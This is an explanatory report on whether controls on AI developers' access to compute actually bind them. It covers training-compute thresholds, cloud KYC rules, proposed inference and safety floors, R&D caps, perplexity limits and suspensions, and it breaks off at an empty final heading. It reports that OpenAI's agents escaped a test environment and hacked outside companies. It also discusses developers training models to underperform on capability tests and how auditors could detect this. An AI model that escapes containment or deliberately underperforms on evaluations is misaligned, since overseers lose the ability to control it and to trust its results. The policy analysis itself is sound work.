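# Do controls on access to compute bind the AI developers they target?

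## How developers get compute, and when a control on it binds

Compute is the processing capacity, mostly specialised AI chips in data centres, that developers use to train, test and run AI models. A compute-access control is any rule that conditions, limits, prices or withdraws a developer's use of that capacity. Governments already apply some of these controls, mainly export controls on advanced chips, and people in AI policy have proposed others, from duties to report large training runs to orders suspending them. Economists say that a rule "binds" a developer if the developer would have acted differently without it. The same rule can easily bind one developer but not another.

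The question became pressing in the summer of 2026, when on 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" ("frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable models). The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,224 a day later, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, which reprinted the text. The signatories wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to deliberately pace the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Anthropic's chief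 executive, Dario Amodei, signed it.

The signatories did not ask for a pause, and they disagree about what should follow. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes several of them. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response. John Schulman, chief scientist at the start-up Thinking Machines, would like the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in.

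A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". In a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to coordinate on the pace of development. There is little sign that any company will slow down much on its own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's October share prospectus as a promise to host outside evaluators and to leave any further slowing to industry-wide arrangements.

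The signatories named no particular tool. Compute is an obvious candidate, for reasons that go back some years before the letter.

### What compute does, and why it attracts regulators

Developers use compute for three kinds of work. In training, chips run a model over a large amount of data and adjust its internal numbers ("weights") until it performs well. Research is mostly smaller experiments that test ideas for the next model. Inference means running a finished model to produce answers. R&D compute consists of the compute used for training, for research, and for any AI systems the developer sets to work on research. External inference means running finished models for outside customers.

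The research organisation Epoch AI estimates the largest developers' computing capacity in H100-equivalents. A chip's H100-equivalent is its peak rate of arithmetic divided by that of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. In 2025 OpenAI divided its capacity roughly evenly between R&D and inference. Epoch AI also found that most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. A rule aimed only at giant training runs would therefore miss much of the compute that advances frontier AI.

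The standard statement of the case for governing AI through compute comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They start from the link between compute and capability. The compute behind notable AI systems had doubled about every six months since 2010, and performance improved predictably as it grew. Data, algorithms and trained models can all be copied at almost no cost. Chips can't, and the authors single out four properties that follow from their being physical things with a peculiar supply chain:

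- Large clusters are detectable. They fill buildings and draw tens of megawatts of power.
- Access is excludable. Whoever holds a chip can keep others off it, and two users cannot have the same processing time at once.
- Quantities are measurable. An inspector can count chips and look up their specifications.
- Supply is concentrated. A single company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors (GPUs, the commonest type of AI chip).

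Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Sastry and colleagues also explain why a regulator might want to act before a model exists. Training is much harder to hide than harmful use of a trained model, because others can copy or steal the weights and run them on relatively few chips.

Their paper acknowledges several weaknesses in the approach. Training compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do. Better algorithms steadily reduce the compute that a given capability requires, and some small specialised models may be dangerous without much compute. Satellite images can reveal a data centre but not what runs inside it. Any worthwhile control also gives developers a reason to evade it. These objections still apply, though some of the paper's examples are dated.

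### Four ways of getting compute

A developer can own its data centres, sign long contracts with cloud providers, rent for short periods, or use the capacity of a partner or parent company. The five developers that Epoch AI tracks use different mixes of these sources. The table gives Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025, with 90% confidence intervals, and each developer's main sources of compute.

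| Developer | Compute in use (million H100-equivalents) | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Parent company's fleet |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Parent company's fleet, plus some rented |
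| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | Owned |

Companies that do only AI rarely own their compute. Before SpaceX acquired it, xAI was the only major one that owned most of the compute it used, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026) reported in April that xAI was expanding from more than 200,000 GPUs to 555,000. An owner pays a great deal up front and has to cover power and upgrades, but no cloud provider can raise its rent or turn off its machines.

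Anthropic and OpenAI get most of their compute through long contracts. Anthropic signed two six-year deals in August 2026 alone, one with a new firm called Volta (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup*) and the other with Nscale, for a reported $45 billion and 460 megawatts (Kobie, 2026, *Reports*). According to its prospectus, Anthropic has committed $895.4 billion through 2045 to compute and chip deals that it largely cannot back out of (The Indian Express, *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*). The largest commitments are $121.3 billion with Google, $120.5 billion with SpaceX and $110 billion with Amazon. Actual spending could be lower because some of the agreements depend on how much capacity the suppliers deliver.

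Short-term rental used to be the normal route for everyone else; a start-up could hire a cluster from Amazon for a few weeks. That market has tightened sharply. In late 2025, CoreWeave, a large specialist AI cloud, began asking smaller customers for three-year commitments where one year had been enough, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*. By autumn 2026, cloud providers often wanted up to 30% of a multiyear contract in advance, and sometimes a guarantor, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. Small amounts of compute can still be rented. A broker called SF Compute, for example, vets obscure data centres around the world and rents out the capacity it finds.

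The partner route covers several kinds of relationship. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory belong to companies with enormous amounts of compute, but they have to share it. Epoch AI's best guess is that DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's compute. The AI researcher Noam Shazeer, whom Google had paid $2.7 billion to bring back in 2024, told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's allocation in favour of another project, and left for OpenAI shortly afterwards. Anthropic's partners Amazon and Google own stakes in it, sell it compute, resell its models and compete with it (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, 2026). Some start-ups also get compute through an investor, on a smaller scale. Y Combinator introduced a shared cluster for the start-ups it backs in July 2026, after one of them had failed to find 120 GPUs for a two-month training run. Partners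 can also refuse, as Meta did in 2026 when it debated supplying Anthropic and decided against it for the time being.

These routes can overlap. Anthropic now buys chips directly from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom for data centres that other firms will operate. It has also reportedly bought commitments for 1.7 gigawatts of gas-fired generators (CNA, *Anthropic secures $3.4 billion generator deal for AI data centers, FT reports*). A rule that covers only one route, such as cloud rental, would reach only part of the compute such a developer uses.

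### What it means for a control to bind

A control binds a developer if lifting it would change what the developer does. A small model from economics makes this definition exact.

Let *c* be the amount of R&D compute that a developer uses in a year. *V*(*c*) is the value, in money, that it expects to get from using that amount, and *p* is the market price of one unit, so *pc* is the bill. The control sets a ceiling, *k*. The developer then chooses *c* to

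maximise *V*(*c*) − *pc*, subject to *c* ≤ *k*.

*V*′(*c*) is the value of one more unit of compute to a developer already using *c* units. We assume that this value falls as *c* rises, because a sensible developer runs its most promising experiments first. With no ceiling, the developer would add compute until it reached *c*\*, the amount at which the next unit is worth its price, so *V*′(*c*\*) = *p*.

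If the ceiling lies above *c*\*, the developer never reaches it. The distance *k* − *c*\* is the slack, and lifting the rule would change nothing. If the ceiling lies below *c*\*, the developer stops at *k* even though another unit would be worth more than its price. The difference is the shadow price, written λ (the Greek letter lambda):

λ = *V*′(*k*) − *p*.

The control binds when λ is above zero. When the control allows more compute than the developer wants, the formula would give a negative value. Economists set λ to zero in that case, because nobody forces the developer to buy the extra compute.

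In an invented example, a thousand chips cost *p* = 20 million dollars a year, and the next thousand are worth *V*′(*c*) = 60 − 0.1*c* million dollars a year, where *c* is the developer's compute in thousands of chips. With no rule, the developer uses 400,000 chips, because the next thousand would then be worth 60 − 40 = 20, which equals their cost.

Now suppose a regulator sets the ceiling at 500. The developer still uses 400, so the slack is 100 and the shadow price is zero. If the regulator lowers the ceiling to 300, the next thousand chips would be worth 60 − 30 = 30 against a price of 20, so the shadow price λ rises to 10. The developer would then pay up to $10,000 a year above the market rate for one more chip. Its yearly surplus, *V*(*c*) − *pc*, falls from $8 billion to $7.5 billion.

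A control can bind without costing the developer much. Under a ceiling of 390,000 chips, the developer gives up only its least valuable work and loses about $5 million. Real training runs don't scale as smoothly as this curve, and losing the last few thousand chips could end a whole project. A fee can have the same effect as a ceiling. With a fee of $10 million per thousand chips on top of the price, the same developer would choose 300,000 chips.

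A ceiling on compute that doesn't bind when it is adopted can also start to bind soon afterwards, as the developer grows. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025. A developer growing steadily at that pace would reach a ceiling 25% above its current compute in about two months, possibly before its first compliance report was due.

In 2026, developers often could not buy all the compute they wanted at the going price, so the model must also include a supply limit, *m*, the most that suppliers can deliver. The developer then faces two limits, and only the lower one restricts how much compute it can get. If suppliers can deliver 250 thousand chips and the legal ceiling is 300 thousand, lifting the ceiling leaves the developer at 250 thousand, so the rule doesn't bind even if the developer wants far more.

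### How to tell from outside

Nobody outside a company can observe *V*, so regulators and researchers have to look for indirect signs that a control binds. If it does, one would expect developers to pay more than the usual price for compute, wait in queues for it, postpone training runs, and spend money on ways around the rule. But an ordinary shortage produces the same four signs, as many cases in 2026 show.

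The price of an hour on an Nvidia Blackwell chip rose from $2.75 to $4.08 in two months in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*. The price of an H100 on a one-year contract went up 60% in a year. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz reported in October that rents for the H200 chip had climbed 160% since January, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The firm invests in technology companies, so its figure deserves some caution, but prices clearly rose. Developers then rationed compute. OpenAI closed its video application Sora partly to free up compute, and its finance chief said the company was passing up projects for lack of capacity. Anthropic's head of compute called the search for capacity "very clearly the bottleneck for all of our progress". The firms and reporters involved attribute the shortage to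 fast-growing demand, above all from AI agents, and slow construction, rather than to any regulatory limit.

Spending on workarounds is equally ambiguous evidence of whether a control binds. Anthropic and one of its builders, TeraWulf, recruited travelling electricians from other regions for a site in New York State, knowing that it would cost more. A developer would do this whenever compute was worth much more to it than the price, whether or not a control was the cause.

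Developers sometimes delay training for reasons other than a compute limit, so a delay alone doesn't show that a limit binds. *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed training a powerful new model because of security concerns. OpenAI also paused training of its own after the July hack.

Comparing the prices that developers pay can help distinguish a binding control from a shortage. A shortage raises prices for everyone, whereas a binding control raises them for the developers it reaches, and the gap should open around the date when the rule takes effect or when firms first expect it. Evidence that a control would not bind can be more direct. A developer that rents spare chips to others at the market price probably values another unit of compute at no more than that price. SpaceX agreed in May 2026 to lease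 more than 300 megawatts to Anthropic, a direct rival of its AI business, which suggests that a modest cap on its compute would not have constrained it at the time. This inference is weaker for a developer that contracted for more than it needed as insurance and plans to grow into it.

### Applying, binding and slowing progress

People who argue about compute controls often confuse three separate claims: that a rule applies to a developer, that it binds that developer, and that it slows AI progress overall. A rule can apply to a developer without binding it, and can bind that developer without slowing overall progress.

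Whether a rule applies to a developer is a legal matter that depends on the regulated perimeter, meaning the firms, places and activities the rule covers. The invented developer from the earlier example wants 400 thousand chips. If a second developer wants only 250 thousand, a ceiling of 300 thousand applies to both but binds only the first. A rule that places duties only on cloud providers or chip sellers can also bind a developer that depends on them, even though the developer has no legal obligations under it.

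Whether a control binds does not determine how much it slows progress. Under the ceiling, the first developer gives up 100 thousand chips' worth of R&D. If a third company outside the perimeter uses those chips for its own R&D, total R&D compute stays the same and the control has only changed who does the work, which economists call leakage. Even without leakage, progress need not slow in proportion to compute. If better algorithms let the first developer do with 300 thousand chips what used to take 400 thousand, it would keep its former pace under the ceiling, though it could have gone faster with the same algorithms and 400 thousand chips. Sastry and colleagues list algorithmic progress among the reasons regulators would have to keep revising any threshold expressed in compute.

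## Graduated controls, from reporting to suspension

A graduated control has steps that a regulator can tighten or loosen as the risk changes. Many people now say they want to pace AI development, but Leicht (2026) complained in November, in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, that nobody knows what pacing means or how a government would do it. Some proposals have nonetheless become fairly specific, and the table lists the main ones in rough order of severity.

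| Control | Who has the duty | What the regulator measures | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-compute threshold | Developer | Arithmetic operations used to train one model | Law in the EU, California and South Korea; in New York from 1 January 2027 |
| KYC rule | Cloud provider | Who the customer is and how much compute it rents | US rule proposed in January 2024, not final a year later |
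| Compute floors | Developer | Share of compute that serves customers or does safety research | Proposed |
| Cap on R&D compute | Developer | Compute spent on improving models | Proposed |
| Capability threshold | Developer | What a model can do, and how good its safeguards are | Proposed |
| Suspension | Developer, cloud provider or chip owner | Whether the work has stopped | Proposed; some companies have paused voluntarily |

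The order is only rough, because even the paperwork for a reporting duty burdens a developer more than a cap set well above the compute it would use.

### Training-compute thresholds

Several governments attach duties to any AI model whose training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP). The threshold is 10²⁵ in the EU's AI Act and 10²⁶ in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. If an H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its peak, 30,000 of them would take a little over three months to perform 10²⁶ operations.

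Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission then presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the developer has to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

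Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers above its compute threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and send state officials summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since the same month, imposes safety duties for models trained with more compute than a threshold the government sets by decree. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and Congress has not passed a replacement.

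None of these laws limits how much compute a developer may use. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) supports this approach, arguing that regulators should use the threshold to find models that deserve a closer look, then use evaluations and risk assessments to decide what the developer must do. Training compute is useful for the first step because a developer can estimate it before training starts, but it is too crude a measure of danger to be used for much more.

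A reporting threshold can still change what a developer does if the developer would otherwise end up just above it. The hypothetical developer from the previous section wants 400,000 chips. If the reporting threshold were equivalent to 390,000 chips, stopping there would cost the developer about $5 million a year, so it would stop only if complying cost more than that. If the threshold were equivalent to 300,000 chips, stopping there would cost it $500 million, and it would almost certainly buy the chips it wants and file the reports. We would therefore expect a few developers to stop just under the threshold and the largest to exceed it and report.

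Regulators can tighten a threshold by lowering the number or by adding duties above it. A fixed number also becomes stricter over time, because training runs keep growing and more developers cross it each year. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to the company, puts today's frontier training runs at about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the EU's threshold. It also claims that a bill Anthropic drafted for Congress would start at 10²⁵. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that a draft leaked in October, but the claim about its threshold comes only from the opinion piece.

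A developer can make a model more capable without crossing the training-compute threshold by using better algorithms, or by training a small model on a large one's answers (distillation). It can also let a finished model reason for longer before answering, which uses inference compute that doesn't count towards the training total. SB 53 closes one loophole by including later fine-tuning in that total, so a developer can't split training into stages and report only the first.

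### Know-your-customer rules for cloud providers

A training threshold relies on the developer's own count of the compute it uses, whereas a know-your-customer (KYC) rule lets the regulator also get information from the cloud provider that rents out the chips.

Banks must verify who their customers are and report suspicious ones. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), proposed that the US government adapt these rules for companies that rent out compute. Government and industry would agree on a compute threshold high enough to exclude ordinary customers, and would revise it as the technology changed. Providers would verify the identity of any customer above the threshold, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the government.

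Egan and Heim think that regulating access through cloud providers has advantages over restricting chip sales. A provider can control exactly how much compute a customer gets and cut the customer off at any time, whereas an exporter can't take back a chip it has sold. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Tim Fist, Egan and colleagues, proposes that providers also help to secure models, verify what developers report and, in some cases, enforce the rules. A government could therefore tighten a know-your-customer (KYC) scheme in stages, by requiring providers first to keep records, then to report, then to check what the customer is doing, and finally to refuse service.

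The US Commerce Department proposed a narrower version in January 2024. Cloud providers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers, but not American ones, and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not issued a final rule when the administration changed a year later. That month, Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the reports on AI training. Dario Amodei was still asking for limits on China's remote access to data centres in November 2026, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

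A customer could get around a KYC rule by dividing its order among several providers, so that each order falls below the reporting threshold, or by renting through subsidiaries and resellers. A government registry that added up the reports would catch some of this, but only if providers reported smaller customers too. Providers may also be reluctant to report their best customers, particularly those they partly own, as Amazon and Google partly own Anthropic. A developer that owns its chips has no provider to report it.

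### Floors on external inference and safety research

Thresholds and KYC rules help a government identify who is using a lot of compute, but they don't restrict what a developer does with it. The most detailed proposal for such restrictions is in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. The group's staff wrote the plan in about a week, in response to the open letter, and call it tentative. They aim to slow the growth of capabilities at US companies to reduce existential risk.

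Under the plan, a company that may not use its chips to build better models should use them to earn money by serving customers, to do safety research, or both. The plan therefore proposes minimum shares, or floors, for each use.

The simplest version is an external-inference floor of 100%, which amounts to a pause. A company could run its existing models for outside customers or leave chips idle, but it could not train models or run experiments. The authors see this as a stopgap that the government could impose with very little preparation. They would skip it if catastrophic capabilities seemed far enough away.

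After that, the government would let training resume under looser floors. The suggested floors are 70% for external inference and 25% for safety research whose results the company must publish. That leaves 5% for all capabilities work, including experiments, training and running AI systems that do research. For a developer with 1.7 million H100-equivalents, roughly OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, the floors would reserve about 1.2 million for customers and 425,000 for published safety research, leaving 85,000 for capabilities work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and inference, which implies that such a developer would otherwise use around ten times as much for R&D.

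Some of the published safety research would probably also improve capabilities. AI Futures models this as equivalent to another 5% of compute, so the two floors together would slow a company about as much as a 90% inference floor alone.

Both floors are shares of a company's total compute, so the amount available for capabilities work rises with that total. If a company's capacity kept quadrupling every year, the 5% left for capabilities work would be as large as its original 50% after about 20 months. A company could also protect its R&D by expanding everything else. Each chip for capabilities work would require 14 for serving customers and 5 for published safety research, a ratio that a company with many customers could meet more easily than one with few.

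Two fixed floors would therefore weaken over time, so under the proposal the government would keep adjusting them. It would measure the capabilities of each company's best models, including those used only internally, with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Some tests would be private so that companies couldn't prepare for them. If capabilities still rose too fast, the government could raise the floors.

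#### How companies could evade the floors

Under a full pause, a company could generate training data to use once training resumed. Its engineers could also keep making inference more efficient, which would give the company more usable compute after the pause. AI Futures calls these the biggest pitfalls of a 100% floor, but notes that the company still could not train a frontier model.

A developer could also get around any inference floor through an outside firm. The firm could buy access to the developer's model, use it to produce synthetic training data, filter and grade the results, and sell them back to the developer. It could do the same with the practice attempts that a model makes in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The developer's accounts would show ordinary sales to a customer, but the compute would have gone into its next model. The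 developer might not need a partner, since it could train on its own logs of customer conversations.

The authors would have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from anyone and not to train on customer data or anything else they retain from external inference. They think harsh penalties and whistleblower protections might be enough to enforce this, but would prefer auditors who work inside the companies with extensive access. The ban on customer data seems easier to check, because the logs sit on the developer's own machines. Purchased data could pass through several firms before reaching the developer, and nobody can reliably tell good synthetic text from human writing.

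Companies could also label capabilities work as safety work. AI Futures doubts that a regulator could separate the two, because most research is a mixture and the company knows far more about it. The safety floor therefore depends on publication. A company that did capabilities research on its published share would pay for all the compute and give the results to its competitors. Publication removes most of the incentive to cheat without anyone having to decide what counts as safety.

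If a company had to publish everything, however, it would avoid using its best models and code in safety experiments, and we might learn little from the research about the systems that matter most. The authors suggest starting the safety floor at around 5%, low enough that little harm would follow if all of it went into capabilities. Companies would publish results and code by default, except for details that auditors agreed they could withhold, such as a model's architecture. The government would raise the floor to 25% once the arrangement was producing useful safety research. Auditors could instead judge whether the work is safety research and estimate how much it would improve the company's frontier models, with no requirement to publish.

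Finally, a company could cheat on the tests that determine the floors by training its models to underperform. The authors expect auditors to catch this by fine-tuning the models on AI research tasks, which should bring out any hidden ability, and by having AI systems search the company's research records for signs of such training.

#### When the floors would apply

AI Futures is confident that aggressive pacing should begin at about the point when companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its staff's median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to start aggressive pacing now, but all favour an immediate trial. They suggest a safety floor of 5% to 20%.

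They also have a serious objection to their own floors. A constant percentage would gain most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak, but time is worth more later, when the dangers are greater and AI systems can help with safety research. They would therefore eventually prefer a limit on risk, with independent assessors estimating each company's chance of causing a catastrophe. They concede that a hostile or incompetent government could abuse such judgements more easily than it could abuse a compute floor that applies equally to every frontier company.

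### Caps on R&D compute, and Amodei's preference for capability thresholds

A cap limits R&D compute directly. Two floors that add up to 95% already imply a cap of 5%, but a government could set the cap as an absolute number of chips or operations, which would not rise as the developer grew. The government would tighten the cap by lowering that number. Developers would have the same reason as under a floor to describe capabilities work as something else, and if the cap excluded safety research, the regulator would again have to distinguish it from capabilities work.

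Amodei raised the idea of a cap in his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and returned to it on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. Only the fifth concerns compute. According to *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026), Amodei suggested two methods in September: limiting the compute that companies use for capabilities research, or blocking models that reach certain levels of capability without matching safety and security. He now prefers to block models because he thinks capability thresholds reward a company for making its models safer, whereas a compute limit only slows it down.

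A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and Amodei suggests CAISSI, the AI safety body within the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The agency could stop a company from training a model, using it internally or releasing it, and would not have to show that the danger was imminent. Parekh describes the result as close to a licence to train. Amodei gives no values for the thresholds, as Diario TI notes, so nobody can yet say which companies they would bind.

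Amodei's approach gives companies a better incentive to invest in safeguards, because under a compute cap, a company that spends heavily on them gets no more R&D compute than one that spends nothing. But his approach requires an agency to judge whether safeguards match capabilities, and companies will try to influence that judgement. Mowshowitz, commenting on the essay, supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that anyone could specify a report that would be hard for a determined company to game. He expects the same problem with tests and audits. A compute cap requires less judgement once the regulator has settled what counts as R&D.

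Amodei's fourth principle would also restrict how developers use compute, without limiting the amount. A company could not use a significantly more capable new model to develop the next frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, with narrow exceptions for safety and security work. An agency could extend the period. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself. Under a stricter rule in the AI Futures plan, only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could assist with AI research. During a waiting period, a developer could still use as much compute as it likes for research by humans and older models, so the restriction would matter most if new models speed up research a great deal.

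### OpenAI's perplexity limits

OpenAI also wants limits on capability. On 22 November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements", according to Mint's *Explained*. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability it gave to the token that actually came at position *i*, in a text of *N* tokens. The log-perplexity is

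*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*, where *n* = *N*,

and perplexity itself is *e* raised to the power *L*. A perfect predictor would give every correct token a probability of 1 and score zero. Lower scores are better.

OpenAI published its own scores. They were measured on a sample of company code kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that models began solving long-standing mathematics problems one after another at about 0.76, and that Pachocki expects further new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct token a geometric average probability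 of about 37%, and a model at 0.69 would give it about 50%.

For a regulator, the appeal of perplexity is that it responds to better algorithms as well as to more chips. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* thinks it a much better guide for pacing than compute alone, for exactly this reason. (METR is an organisation that evaluates AI models.)

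Pachocki himself lists several weaknesses. Companies test on different data, which makes scores hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about. Nobody knows the lowest possible score. As models approach it, small improvements may bring larger jumps in ability, so a regulator would have to set limits in ever finer steps.

Mowshowitz's remaining worry, the most damaging for a limit that is supposed to bind, is that perplexity reflects pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It misses what developers add later, including the step-by-step reasoning that greatly improved models after GPT-4. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. A perplexity limit just below GPT-4's score would have left OpenAI free to make nearly all the progress of those years. A developer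 facing such a limit today could hold pretraining steady and move its compute to reinforcement learning. Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" leaves room for tests that would catch this, but he doesn't specify them.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the proposal eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They write that companies should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and that the first test should be whether humans can monitor the model. This is close to Amodei's fifth principle, but Amodei wants Congress to pass a law, while OpenAI gives government no role and proposes no penalty for a company that crosses a limit. Reuters observed that Pachocki's original proposal didn't specify what the safety milestone was, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it, according to International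 Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

### The Institute for Progress's reallocation proposal

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, is more hesitant about slowing AI development. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan accept that companies are progressing rapidly towards automating AI research, but are less sure how much this will accelerate capabilities or how dangerous it will be. They favour preparing now to pace self-improvement, even though pacing may turn out to be unnecessary.

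If government intervention in automated AI research becomes necessary, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes that the government first specify the point at which this research is likely to pose severe risks. Once companies passed that point, the government would give them incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research and towards work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI.

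An incentive would steer companies towards much the same activities as the AI Futures floors, since serving customers spreads existing AI and safety research makes automation safer. But a floor is compulsory and applies to all of a company's compute, while an incentive would be optional and apply only to a narrow class of research. An incentive changes behaviour only if it is worth more to the company than the research it gives up, and that research could be very valuable near the threshold. In the earlier model, a subsidy smaller than the shadow price of the compute would not persuade a developer to cut back all the way to the level that a cap would impose.

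Fist and colleagues want any intervention not to disadvantage more cautious companies and countries or create a regulator that a few companies could capture. They also want it to slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, which counts against broad limits on compute.

### How likely the stronger controls are to become law

Floors, caps and government capability thresholds need political support that they don't yet have. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* why a strong federal law would still be difficult to pass. He thinks a bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But President Trump opposes binding AI regulation, and overriding his veto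 would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

Wiblin expects more from measures that already have bipartisan support, such as requiring companies to protect their models from theft before they train more powerful ones. That rule would also control access to compute, because it would make training conditional on security. States can also act without the federal government, and Amodei wants any federal law to leave them free to set stricter rules.

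### Suspending access to compute

A government could suspend R&D by ordering the developer to stop, a cloud provider to cut it off, or the owner of the chips to shut them down. The order could cover one training run, one company or every frontier developer. Amodei wants an agency to be able to block particular models, but he rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

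People disagree about how ready the US is to impose such controls. AI Futures believes the government could already require companies to pace development, with little setup, though some measures might need approval from Congress. Fist and colleagues think their more selective approach would be impossible without preparation. Both could be right, because it is easier to stop all training than to stop only the dangerous part.

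Companies' own pauses show how much AI development a suspension can leave untouched. OpenAI says that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. But UA.News reports that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, and that Amodei acknowledges this will make up for some of the delay. An order that stopped only large training runs would also let smaller-scale research continue. Most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to research and experiments, so such an order could miss more compute than it covered.

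A suspension across several countries would be harder to verify, because a government would have to worry about another state's secret data centres as well as companies breaking the rules. AI Futures suggests that without preparation, each country might have to switch off the large majority of its AI chips for a time, which would also interrupt services for ordinary customers. Countries that prepared could instead modify data centres so that the chips could run finished models but not train new ones.

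Lifting a suspension is also dangerous. Unless the order also stops construction, companies keep adding chips while their R&D is paused. A developer whose compute quadrupled during a year-long suspension would restart with all of it, along with any training data it had stored. AI Futures worries that this could cause very rapid progress after a long international agreement collapsed. It is less concerned about a pause by the US alone, which it expects could last only about a year before China caught up.

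## Why the same control binds some developers and not others

Suppose a government applies one of these controls to every frontier developer. Whether it binds a particular developer will depend on who owns the developer's chips, where those chips are, and what resources the developer can fall back on, meaning cash, spare chips, and any other business that could use the compute the rule takes away from research. An example with invented numbers shows how these factors matter, before we turn to the real companies.

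### An example with three developers

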